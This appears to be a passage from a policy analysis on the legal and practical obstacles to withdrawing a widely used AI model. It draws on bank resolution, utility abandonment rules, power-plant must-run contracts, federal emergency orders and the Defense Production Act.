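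The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits would cost $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for SVB, and planned to recover the money from other banks. Shareholders lost their investments, and most senior executives lost their jobs. The FDIC ran SVB as a bridge bank and sold its deposits and loans within two weeks.

Officials thus closed the company and protected the function that others relied on, which was access to money for wages and bills. This is encouraging for anyone who might have to withdraw an AI model, since SVB closed despite widespread dependence on it. It also shows that withholding a label doesn't prevent a rescue. SVB's customers were just as dependent on it without the label, and over a weekend officials discovered how much that mattered, with little planning in place.

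SVB's British subsidiary was a separate bank, but it relied on its parent for technology and could not have survived alone. The Bank of England had judged that the subsidiary performed no critical functions and had planned an ordinary insolvency. Instead, it sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 in less than 72 hours, partly to keep customers' accounts working. Officials may therefore find reasons to preserve even a service they had considered safe to close.

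### MetLife's fight against the label

Banks and insurers sometimes object to being designated as important to the financial system. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled the designation in March 2016. She ruled that the council should have assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into distress and considered what designation would cost the company. The government later dropped its appeal.

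The MetLife ruling still influences policy. In March 2026 the council proposed to restore most of its 2019 guidance and raise the threshold for designation, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) linked the ruling to two features of the proposal, a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of how likely distress is. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported that the proposal has the support of Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer.

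The ruling freed MetLife from the obligations that came with the "systemically important" label, but it did not reduce the company's effect on its customers. An AI developer could bring a similar case if the government attached a costly duty to prepare for shutdown to such a label. If the law required officials to show that a shutdown was likely, they might lose, because experts disagree widely about how likely a model is to be dangerous. Congress could avoid this problem by basing the duty on the damage an unprepared shutdown would cause, just as the Basel score is based on the damage a bank's failure would cause.

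### OpenAI and the government backstop

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could provide a "backstop" for the company's spending on data centres. Federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", she said, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). The guarantees would have been an explicit version of the too-big-to-fail subsidy, as lenders would have charged OpenAI less because taxpayers bore part of the risk.

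Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported that Friar withdrew the suggestion that night, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. However, Common Dreams quoted Altman as saying that, given AI's likely economic impact, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". The two statements are compatible, because a company can decline a guarantee today and still expect help in a crisis.

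The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware reported. But Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI that she feared it was laying the groundwork for government guarantees.

Anton Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI benefits mainly from seeming too big to fail, whether or not a bailout comes. The impression helps it win favourable policy, because a government that fears a stock market crash will hesitate to withdraw support. It also reassures the investors and foreign governments that sign large contracts with the company. Each contract gives another powerful organisation a reason to want OpenAI to survive. In Leicht's view, Friar's mistake was to state the idea openly, which forced the government to reject it.

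Leicht nonetheless doubts that a bailout would come. Governments rescued carmakers in 2009 for their jobs and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 for its military value, but OpenAI employs few people and a crash would cast doubt on AI's strategic value. AI is also unpopular with voters. His most persuasive point is that other companies could reuse much of what a failed AI company left behind, including its data centres and staff. A car factory is much harder to convert. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. That argument was stronger when technology companies paid for their own expansion.

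By November 2026, AI companies were borrowing heavily from banks, insurers and pension funds. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator, put investment in AI that year at nearly $1 trillion and warned that investors might be counting on a rescue like the one in 2008. He wants Congress to rule out a rescue now, but such a promise is easier to make before a crisis than to keep during one. In 2023, the FDIC dropped its initial plan for Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors within two days.

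### Leniency for Nvidia

The US government has since intervened to help an AI company, though with leniency instead of money. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal, and the sector lost $500 billion in value in six days, according to Schiff. The board reinstated him after 11 days. President Trump said he had persuaded the directors, partly by assuring them that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws (Osmonbekov, *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that the falling share price had helped his case. Some critics called it the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026).

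This kind of leniency is closer to the shutdown problem than a loan would be, because a government that won't enforce existing law against a company for fear that markets might fall could also hesitate to order a dangerous model offline. But nobody had proposed stopping any of Nvidia's products. The same administration had also expelled Claude from the Pentagon and restricted Anthropic's newest models earlier that year, so economic importance evidently doesn't protect every AI company equally.

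Public ownership could make the conflict of interest worse. The government took a 9.9% stake in Intel in 2025, and White House officials said Trump's talk of a stake in Nvidia should be taken seriously (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). In June, Trump had also spoken favourably of a public partnership with AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A government that owned part of an AI developer would lose money by withdrawing the developer's main model. It might also find the company easier to command. Court documents showed that Intel's board felt it had little choice about handing over the shares.

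### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Regulators usually put a bank into resolution because it can't pay what it owes. An AI system might have to be shut down because it is dangerous, even while its developer is making large profits. A solvent developer can afford a long court case and a lobbying campaign, which a failed bank's managers can't mount once they have been removed. It can also afford to help customers move to another system, as Anthropic offered to do for the Pentagon.

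Officials would also have a weaker basis for acting against an AI system. Even deciding that a bank has failed takes some judgement. FINMA considered Credit Suisse no longer viable that Sunday although its capital still met the legal requirements. But regulators could see how much money was leaving the bank each day, and no comparable figure measures how dangerous a model is.

The bigger difference is that bank resolution keeps the business running under new control, which wouldn't help if an AI model were itself dangerous. The danger would transfer to the new owner along with the model. Resolution would suit an AI developer that went bankrupt with sound models, since an administrator could keep them available while customers looked for alternatives. A model is also harder to replace than a bank. SVB's customers could use their money in the same way at a new bank, but a hospital would have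 to test a new model before trusting it to sort urgent referrals.

A government could rescue an AI developer without keeping any particular model running. For example, it could lend the developer billions of dollars while ordering one of its models offline. Anthropic lost its two newest models for 18 days in June 2026 and stayed in business. Wanting to save a developer would give officials a reason to spare a model only if that model earned so much of the developer's income that withdrawing it would threaten the whole business.

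The comparison with banking holds better for moral hazard, which could affect an AI system's users as much as its developer. In 2023, companies that had kept all their money at SVB fared no worse than companies that had spread their deposits among several banks. If governments always kept widely used models running, a hospital that paid for a fallback would gain nothing from it, and its managers would have good reason to cut it from the next budget.

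## How do utility rules stop a company from withdrawing a service?

American gas pipelines, telephone carriers and railways generally need a regulator's permission before they permanently stop serving customers. No known law puts a comparable duty on developers of frontier AI models (the most capable ones), but scholars have proposed regulating such companies with tools from utility law. If a legislature copied the telephone rules without adding a safety exception, a developer might have to wait more than six weeks before lawfully withdrawing a dangerous model.

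### The duty to serve

A utility with a duty to serve must supply, and keep supplying, everyone in its area who asks and pays a reasonable price. Governments have usually imposed this duty in return for a franchise, the right to be an area's only supplier. One company can lay a single set of gas pipes more cheaply than two rivals can lay parallel sets, but a monopoly leaves customers with no other supplier. Regulators therefore limit the company's prices, but those limits would achieve little if the company could respond by threatening to leave.

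Customers also spend money assuming the service will continue. A factory built beside a railway line cannot move when the line closes, and a town that heats its homes with gas cannot replace every boiler in a month.

AI developers have not made this bargain, since they have no exclusive territory and set their own prices. But a hospital that has rebuilt its referral system around one model is in much the same position as the factory beside the railway, whether or not the developer promised to keep offering it.

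### Permission to leave

The three federal regimes use similar language but differ greatly in speed.

| | Natural gas | Telecommunications | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Natural Gas Act, section 7(b) | Communications Act, section 214 | 49 U.S.C. 10903 |
| Who applies, and to whom | The pipeline company, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | The carrier, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | The railway, to the Surface Transportation Board |
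| Test | The gas supply has run too low to justify continuing, or "public convenience or necessity" permits the company to stop | Stopping will not harm present or future public convenience and necessity | Public convenience and necessity require or permit the railway to stop, taking account of rural and community development |
| Time | No fixed limit | Automatic approval on the 31st day after public notice, unless the FCC intervenes | About six months for a full application |
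| Emergency exception | None for permanent abandonment, though safety officials can order a pipeline shut | Yes, for conditions beyond the carrier's control | Railways can suspend service temporarily over damaged or unsafe track |

The gas process can take years. In September 2020, Stingray Pipeline Company asked to sell part of its offshore network in the Gulf of Mexico to a company outside FERC's jurisdiction, because the pipes were carrying less gas each year and cost more than they earned. Two weeks later, a hurricane disabled one 25-mile segment. FERC approved the sale in June 2023, on the condition that Stingray either repair the segment or show that the one customer with a guaranteed right to use it accepted the outage.

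Stingray objected that repairs would cost $7–9 million and benefit very little traffic, but a federal appeals court upheld the condition. *Stingray Pipeline Company, L.L.C. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Wilkins, 2024) placed the burden of proof on the company. Stingray had shown that the customer was worth little to it, but had not established the pipeline's value to the customer.

Four years after the storm, the segment was still out of service. FERC could stop Stingray from withdrawing service on its own terms, but that had not restored the flow of gas. A continuity duty for AI might likewise leave a developer in breach of the law for as long as a suspended model stayed off, but not bring the model back.

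The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sometimes refuses to let a company abandon its facilities. In April 2025 it denied NGO Transmission's application to reclassify its pipelines as local distribution, which would have taken them out of federal regulation (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Denies NGO Transmission, Inc.'s Application to Abandon Jurisdictional Facilities*, 2025). A year later, in *Revisions to the Blanket Certificate Program* (2026), FERC proposed letting pipeline companies build more and larger projects without individual approval, but repeated that a company needs prior approval to abandon a service.

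The telephone rules have loosened more. Before March 2026, a "dominant" carrier, roughly one with market power, had to wait 60 days for automatic approval to withdraw a service, while others waited 31. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) set the wait at 31 days for every carrier. The commission wanted companies to replace old copper lines with modern networks. According to *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), one provider reported spending about $6 billion a year to maintain copper for a shrinking number of customers.

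The industry had asked the FCC to go further and waive the permission requirement wherever alternatives existed. The FCC declined because some places still have no adequate replacement, and closing a service without review could cut off emergency calls or medical alarms. But it rarely blocks a carrier from withdrawing a service. Dominant carriers have filed about 12 applications a year since 2013, and only about a tenth drew objections. The FCC removed three applications from the automatic process and later approved all three. In practice, section 214 mostly gives customers time to object and to find another service.

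Railways face the most elaborate procedure. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Abandonment and Discontinuance of Rail Lines and Rail Transportation* (1996, as amended), a railway must mark a line for planned abandonment on a public map at least 60 days before applying to abandon it. It must then notify the line's main users, state governors, unions and the Defense Department, among others. Opponents have 45 days from the application to file a protest. The Surface Transportation Board must also consider the effect on rural communities and require protection for employees, according to OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *49 USC 10903*.

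Under a neighbouring section of the law, published by GovInfo, anyone may offer to buy or subsidise the line in the four months after the application. This is a sensible way to save a useful but unprofitable line. Applying the same rule to a dangerous AI model would be perverse, because a buyer could keep the model running after its developer had decided it was unsafe.

Rail rules may loosen too. In March 2026 the Surface Transportation Board (2026) proposed simpler environmental reviews, partly to reduce barriers to leaving the industry. The Board's *Case Status* listed November 2026 as the expected date of the next step.

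### Paying a power plant to stay open

Some power plants stay open because their owners are paid not to close them. If an owner announces plans to close a plant and the grid operator finds that the closure would make the local network unreliable, the two can sign a "reliability must-run" contract. Customers then pay the plant's costs until new power lines or other plants can take over.

Talen Energy announced in 2023 that it would retire two power plants near Baltimore, Brandon Shores and Wagner, by June 2025. PJM, the regional grid operator, concluded that the area needed the plants until new transmission lines were in place. In a settlement that Talen Energy (2025) announced, the company agreed to keep them running until May 2029 for fixed payments of about $145 million a year for Brandon Shores and $35 million a year for Wagner.

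The price was disputed. FERC's own trial staff had calculated that $97 million a year would cover both plants' costs, and Talen had first asked for about $216 million. FERC approved the $180 million compromise because it saw other benefits in the settlement. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), a state agency that represents residential customers, is challenging that decision in court.

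In May 2026 PJM asked Talen to keep the plants open for two more years, until May 2031 (Bryson (2026), in *Formal Request for Extension of RMR CORS Term*), and FERC approved the extension in August. This brings the fixed payments to $1.08 billion over six years, before deducting the plants' earnings in PJM's market. Brandon Shores will now run until 11 years after the first announcement that it would stop burning coal, according to Sierra Club's *FERC Approves Brandon Shores and Wagner Plant’s RMR Extension* (2026).

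PJM had expected the original transmission projects to be enough. According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to reject cost proposal*, they fell short because forecasts of electricity demand from data centres had grown. While the replacement was under construction, the system it had to support became larger. The same could happen to a hospital that agreed to stop using an AI model in two years but kept connecting new departments to it in the meantime.

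Must-run contracts can also encourage owners to announce closures, if the contracts pay well above the owners' costs. An AI developer might similarly threaten to retire an old model in the hope that its users or the government would pay to keep it available. Paying might still be reasonable if the developer's only complaint was the cost of running the model, since hospitals would gain time to switch. It would be a poor use of public money if the developer had found the model to be dangerous.

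These contracts are separate from the federal emergency orders that have kept other closing plants open. An appeals court threw out one of those orders in September 2026 (Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

### Bulb Energy and special administration

A duty to serve is hard to enforce against a company that has run out of money. Britain deals with this through special administration, a form of insolvency for companies that provide essential services. An ordinary administrator works mainly for the company's creditors. Under the Energy Act 2011, the special administrator of a failed energy supplier must instead keep customers supplied at the lowest cost reasonably practicable, until someone rescues the company or takes over its customers.

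When a small supplier fails, the energy regulator, Ofgem, normally transfers its customers to a competitor within days. Bulb Energy, with about 1.5 million customers, was too large for that when it failed in November 2021, after wholesale gas prices had risen far above what it could charge. Ofgem and the government used the special regime for the first time on an energy supplier, and ministers initially made about £1.7 billion available so that the administrators could keep buying energy. Octopus Energy took over the customers in December 2022.

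Bulb was fairly easy to replace because it owned no power stations or pipes. It bought energy and sent bills, and its customers' supply stayed the same under Octopus. A bankrupt AI developer would be harder to keep going, because its administrator would need the model's weights, the data-centre contracts and enough engineers to run the model.

If a developer went bankrupt, Parliament could use special administration to give the hospital a year's notice. But, as with bank resolution, an administrator whose legal purpose was to keep the service running would be badly placed to decide to shut down the model itself, unless the law expressly allowed it.

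### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some applications of machine learning have the economics of a utility. They are expensive to build and cheap to extend to one more user, and a system with many users collects data that helps it stay ahead of rivals.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman later examined the whole chain from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. They proposed borrowing tools from the regulation of networks and utilities, including requiring companies to serve customers on equal terms and separating those companies from businesses that compete with their customers.

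The monopoly argument is stronger for cloud computing than for models. Among British financial firms, the cloud market is much more concentrated than the model market. Customers can also often switch between competing models, whereas gas customers can't switch to another set of pipes.

Both works are mainly about market power, and a law can require equal treatment without restricting a company's freedom to withdraw a service. American airlines are common carriers, which must accept any paying customer on the same terms, but they have mostly been free to drop routes since deregulation in 1978. Congress could similarly require a developer to sell access to a model fairly while the model is on offer, but let the developer retire it at any time.

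No frontier developer is known to be under a utility-style continuity duty today. The three American statutes apply to natural gas companies, telecommunications carriers and railways, and selling access to a model does not make a developer one of these. A federal appeals court held in January 2025 that even broadband internet access falls outside the rules for telecommunications carriers. Developers do sign contracts that promise notice or a certain level of availability. A developer that breaks such a promise would normally owe its customer money, but it would not need a regulator's permission to stop. The closest things to a legal duty are China's rules for critical-system operators that dissolve, and the Trump administration's improvised demand that Anthropic keep supplying the Pentagon for six months.

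### A dangerous model under the telephone rules

Suppose Congress applied section 214 to AI developers word for word. A developer then discovers that its most widely used model will help attackers break into hospital networks if they phrase their requests in a certain way. The developer cannot fix the flaw quickly and wants to withdraw the model. One of its customers is the hospital that uses the model to sort referrals.

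| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer notifies customers and files an application that describes the replacements available and explains why the public would not suffer |
| 14 | FCC staff, who have ten business days to check the application, publish a notice of it |
| 29 | The period for objections ends; the hospital has objected because it has not tested another model |
| 45 | The developer receives automatic permission, unless the FCC has decided to look more closely |
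| After 45 | If it has, the FCC reviews the case with no fixed deadline |

In the earlier invented example, a model had an expected harm of $1 billion, spread evenly over a year. A 45-day wait would account for about $123 million of that. The wait could be much more dangerous than this average suggests, because the developer would have to announce the withdrawal to customers and the public, and attackers might look for the reason while the model was still running.

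A closer review could go badly for the developer. The FCC has traditionally considered five factors:

1. The financial impact on the carrier of continuing the service.
2. The general need for the service.
3. The need for the particular facilities.
4. Higher charges for the alternatives.
5. Whether adequate alternatives exist.

A popular model probably makes money, so the first factor would count against withdrawal. The hospital's evidence would be relevant to the second and fifth factors, and the fourth would also favour the hospital if rival models cost more. None of the factors covers danger, but the developer could still raise it under the broader test of public convenience and necessity, which the FCC treats as including public safety. However, the commission has mostly dealt with the danger of losing a service, such as a failed emergency call, and has little experience with services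 that are themselves dangerous.

The emergency exception may not help either. A carrier that loses service to a storm or to copper thieves can apply for permission to discontinue it up to 65 days afterwards, and the permission dates from the filing unless the FCC objects within 15 days. But the FCC defines an emergency as conditions "beyond the control of such carrier". A developer might qualify if an intruder corrupted its model, but it would have a weaker claim if it found a flaw in its working model and chose to turn it off. Section 214 also lets the FCC authorise a temporary stop, but the carrier has to ask for it.

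A carrier needs permission to "reduce, or impair" a service as well as to end it, so even restricting an AI system could require permission. A developer that blocked all questions about network security as a precaution might impair the service for the many customers whose job is to defend networks.

The FCC recently stopped requiring a company that resells another carrier's telephone service to file its own application when that carrier replaces the underlying technology. The reseller now only has to notify its customers. A similar rule would be worth adopting for AI, because without one, hundreds of companies that had built products on a withdrawn model would each need permission to stop selling those products.

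Some developers would switch the model off on the first day and defend themselves later, particularly if the danger were obvious. The law would matter more in uncertain cases. If a company thought there was a 2% chance of disaster and knew that stopping without permission was illegal, its lawyers would probably advise it to apply for permission and wait.

### The exception for safety

Utility law already lets companies stop a service first in an emergency and seek permission later. In Texas, an electricity company that knows of a dangerous condition may disconnect a customer without notice for as long as the condition lasts. Railways can suspend traffic over a damaged bridge without first applying to abandon the line, though a suspension that goes on too long can become an unlawful abandonment.

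The rules for gas pipelines most clearly separate permanent abandonment from a safety shutdown. FERC decides whether a company may abandon a pipeline for good. Under a different statute, the Transportation Secretary can order a hazardous pipeline out of use, even before holding a hearing if delay would risk serious harm. A company can therefore be under an order to stop operating a pipeline while it still has a duty not to abandon it permanently.

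A law on AI could copy this division. The developer could suspend a model at once if it reasonably believed the model posed a serious danger, but would have to inform a regulator soon afterwards. It would need permission only to withdraw the model permanently. This exception would remove the legal obstacle to suspending a dangerous model, but the hospital would still depend on the model and would lose its referral system when the model was suspended.

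The difficult part would be deciding how much evidence of danger a developer needs. An engineer can measure a gas leak, but experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all. If the law copied Texas and required a known danger, a developer might have to wait until someone had been hurt. California offers a more suitable precedent. In October 2019 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses because forecast high winds might bring down its lines and start fires. Most of those customers faced no danger from their own supply. State regulators permit such shutoffs as a last resort and review them afterwards.

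A looser standard would also be easier to abuse. A developer that was losing money on an old model could say it was retiring the model for safety and avoid giving customers the required notice. Stingray told FERC that its damaged pipeline was out of service only temporarily, and admitted much later that it wanted to sell the line without repairing it. A regulator could guard against this by reviewing each suspension within a few weeks and fining developers that had invented the danger. It should not make developers prove the danger before suspending a model, because that would bring back the 45-day wait.

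## Can emergency powers force a system to keep running?

Emergency powers can keep a system running for a while, and sometimes for much longer than the law seems to intend. Since May 2025, the US Energy Department has used one such power to keep several ageing power plants open past their closing dates. No government is known to have used emergency powers to keep an AI model running. The US would most likely use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of a company's other business. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

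### The coal plant that could not close

The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan has burned coal since 1962. Its owner, Consumers Energy, asked state regulators in June 2021 for permission to retire it early, and they approved a settlement a year later. The Michigan Attorney General (2025), who had signed the settlement, said the plan would save customers nearly $600 million. Consumers Energy had arranged replacement power, and both the regulators and MISO, the regional grid operator, had concluded this power would more than make up for the loss of the plant.

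Campbell was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available for another 90 days. He relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which applies in wartime or when the secretary determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating facilities, or "other causes". Wright has renewed the order six times.

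| Order | End date | Progress of the legal challenges |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21 August 2025 | Michigan had begun its challenge |
| Second | 19 November 2025 | Opponents had filed objections in September |
| Third | 17 February 2026 | The department had published its answer to those objections in January |
| Fourth | 18 May 2026 | An appeals court had heard arguments about the first order three days before |
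| Fifth | 16 August 2026 | The court had not yet ruled |
| Sixth | 14 November 2026 | The court had cancelled the first order in September |
| Seventh | 12 February 2027 | The department has asked for a rehearing |

Together the seven orders cover 630 days. They direct MISO to keep the plant available and run it at the lowest cost to customers, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

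Unlike most things that proved hard to close, Campbell had a fallback. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, and PJM needed new power lines before it could do without Talen's plants. Consumers Energy had spent years lining up replacements for the plant, and expert regulators had approved them. The company wanted to close Campbell and the state agreed, so the main obstacle was the federal order. The department issued that order under section 202(c), which it could have used even if energy had not been listed as a critical infrastructure sector.

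The Department of Energy justified keeping the plant available partly because a coal plant is difficult to restart once it has retired, a point that *Order No. 202-26-22* repeated from an earlier renewal. When he issued the seventh order, Wright said that keeping such plants available had "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", according to Headwaters Wire's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available to meet emergency* (2026). The department also cited a report by federal and industry reliability bodies on the previous winter's storms. *Cost of the Campbell* (Leach, 2026) reported that the county's commissioners had voted 9–1 for a symbolic resolution against closing the plant.

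The difficulty of restarting a system is a good argument for briefly delaying its shutdown while officials check the replacement plan, but a weaker one for extending that delay a seventh time. The argument would be weaker still for AI, because a developer that kept a withdrawn model's weights and still had enough computing power could restore the model.

The orders also could not make an old plant reliable. Challengers told the court that one of Campbell's units went offline when the grid was under strain on 23 June 2025, and that another had not run since the first order (Greene, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*). A government that ordered a developer to keep a model available might have the same problem, particularly if the engineers who maintained it had moved to other work.

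### Who pays for the extra months

Consumers Energy reported net costs of $259 million up to 30 June 2026, or about $640,000 a day. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company had spent more than $300 million by November.

Two weeks after the first order, the company asked federal regulators to let it pass these costs on, and they agreed in FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025). The method they approved spreads the costs over utilities in 11 states. Evers (2026), the governor of Wisconsin, complained to Wright that Wisconsin families would be paying for a Michigan plant that its owner had meant to shut.

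This arrangement removed much of the company's reason to resist. Consumers Energy joined the court case on the department's side to protect its right to recover its costs. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations had to argue for closing the plant. An AI developer might do the same as Consumers Energy if the government ordered it to keep a model running and paid it generously. A developer that wanted to shut the model down because of the danger would have a stronger motive to challenge the order in court than one that wanted to save money.

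### A ruling that came a year too late

On 11 September 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the first order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply when that risk calls for immediate action by the department rather than by the states.

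Pillard relied partly on where Congress had placed the emergency power in the statute. The two provisions just before it encourage utilities to plan together and let a state or utility ask for a federal order, so she inferred that Congress had meant the emergency power as a last resort. States have also decided for almost a century which power plants to build and close, and until 2025 federal officials had used section 202(c) for short crises such as storms. The department's reading would have let it choose its preferred power sources in any state. According to Howland, the court warned that this reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market.

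By then the order in question had been out of effect for more than a year. The ruling did not cancel the sixth order, which was in force. Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026) reported that the department asked the full court in October to rehear the case. A group of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the judges had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. On 13 November Wright issued the seventh order.

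The Department of Energy's 90-day emergency power has worked as a ban on closure because the department renews its orders faster than courts rule on them. Opponents must ask the department to reconsider each order before they can take it to court. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to the second order two months after that order had ended. The ruling on the first order took 476 days, and Wright issued five more orders in the meantime. After the sixth order, Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel accused the department of trying to make the plant run "indefinitely", according to Michigan Public's *Michigan AG challenges the US Department of Energy again* (2026).

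The text of the law does little to prevent this. In 2015, Congress limited orders that may conflict with environmental rules to 90 days, but it let the department renew them for as long as it finds them necessary, with no maximum number of renewals.

Besides Campbell, the Department of Energy has issued similar orders for coal plants in Indiana, Colorado, Washington state and Florida, and for an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania, according to ABC News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). The department's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) announced another order for a Florida coal plant on 30 November, 11 weeks after the department lost in court.

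Section 202(c) covers electricity, so the department could not use it to keep a model online. A similar power over AI could be more dangerous, because a power plant's hazards are mostly familiar. In the earlier invented example, each 90-day order to keep the model running would add about $247 million of expected harm.

### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the military could get steel and other supplies ahead of civilian buyers. The Act's central power lets officials give a contract a priority rating. The company that receives a rated contract must accept the work and do it before any unrated work that would delay it. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, although the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

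The second power, allocation, lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to particular uses. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can tell a company to reserve capacity for future defence orders, to limit how much of a resource goes to one use, or to take or stop a specific action. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market.

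| Power | What officials could ask of an AI company | Could it keep a model running? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority contract | Serve a defence customer first when computing capacity is short | Yes, for that customer and for the length of the contract, if the company must accept it |
| Allocation | Reserve servers for defence work, or move them from one use to another | Possibly, but officials could equally take servers away from a model |
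| Loans and purchases | Accept money to expand or maintain capacity | Only if the company agrees |
| Information gathering | Report on its models, tests and computing power | No |

The Act defines "national defense" much more broadly than ordinary speech does, including energy production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. A designation could therefore help a president justify a priority order for a model used by hospitals or banks. The designation would not be strictly necessary, because the Act has its own definition of critical infrastructure, which, like the 2001 definition, is based on how much damage the loss of a system would do. Of the American powers that might stop a developer from withdrawing a model, this one is most closely tied to the critical infrastructure label.

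Presidents have used the Act to keep civilian supplies flowing. In January 2001, gas companies were reluctant to sell to Pacific Gas and Electric, which was running out of money during California's energy crisis. President Clinton ordered them to keep selling, and President Bush extended the order into early February, so the companies had to comply for only a few weeks.

In April 2020, when COVID-19 was closing meat-processing plants, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act and described the closures as a threat to critical infrastructure. He gave the agriculture secretary power to order plants to stay open but did not himself order any to do so, although newspapers widely reported that he had. Tyson Foods, a meat company facing lawsuits over workers' deaths, later claimed that it had been acting under federal direction. A federal appeals court rejected that claim and did not accept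 that belonging to a critical industry was enough to show this.

Before 2026, the only notable use of the Act on AI developers was milder. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report on the training and testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The priority and allocation powers are also temporary. In 2018 Congress extended them to 30 September 2025. An order issued after that date would have no force unless a later extension covered it, so a developer that received one would have reason to check this first.

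### Could the Act compel a developer to supply or change a model?

Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has decided how far the Act reaches. The answer probably depends on which of several demands the government makes.

The government would find it easiest to defend a demand for a model that the developer already sells, on the terms it already offers. The Act covers services as well as goods, and access to a hosted model is a service on any ordinary reading. A developer with too few chips to serve all its customers could have to serve the Pentagon first.

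The government would have a weaker case if it wanted the same model without the developer's limits on use, which was the main issue in the dispute with Anthropic. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may generally turn down a rated order from a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale, and a developer would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had already given the military looser terms than other customers, which suggests that the limits were negotiable. It could also point out that the Act lets the president require companies to perform contracts that he considers necessary, and that a department's rules cannot take away a power that Congress granted.

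A demand to retrain the model would go furthest. The rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude without its trained restrictions would arguably be a new product. The government could best respond that developers often adapt models for large customers, so custom training is part of what they sell. But even if the order bound the company, officials could not stop its engineers from resigning, because the Act does not cover employment contracts, and very few people know how to retrain a frontier model.

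Retraining also raises a free speech question. Courts have treated some computer code as protected expression, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. A developer could argue that choosing how a model answers is an editorial judgement. The government would describe the model as equipment, whose maker has no more right to object than the maker of a radio. Both descriptions partly fit a large language model, and the courts have not settled which should prevail.

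None of these arguments quite covers a developer that wants to withdraw a model from everyone. Suppose a company finds a dangerous flaw in its most popular model and tells all its customers that the service will end on Friday. On Thursday the Pentagon sends it a rated order for another year of access. The company could say that it no longer supplies this service and that priority means little when there are no other customers. The government could answer that the president may require anyone he finds "capable" of doing the work to accept the order, and that a company with the weights and servers is plainly capable.

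A complete withdrawal therefore seems to carry less legal risk for a developer than a selective one. A developer that refused the Pentagon but kept serving banks would struggle to claim it had left the business. This is awkward for safety, because a developer might have good reasons to cut off only the most dangerous use.

The Act also protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Congress meant this protection mainly for suppliers that break civilian contracts to fill military ones. If it also covered harm from a model that the government had ordered a developer to keep running, the developer would lose one of its main financial reasons to object.

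Orders under the Act would matter less where the government already holds its own copy of an AI system. Anthropic could not switch off the version of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the military did not need an emergency power to keep using it, though it would have needed one to get updates.

### Where emergency powers run out

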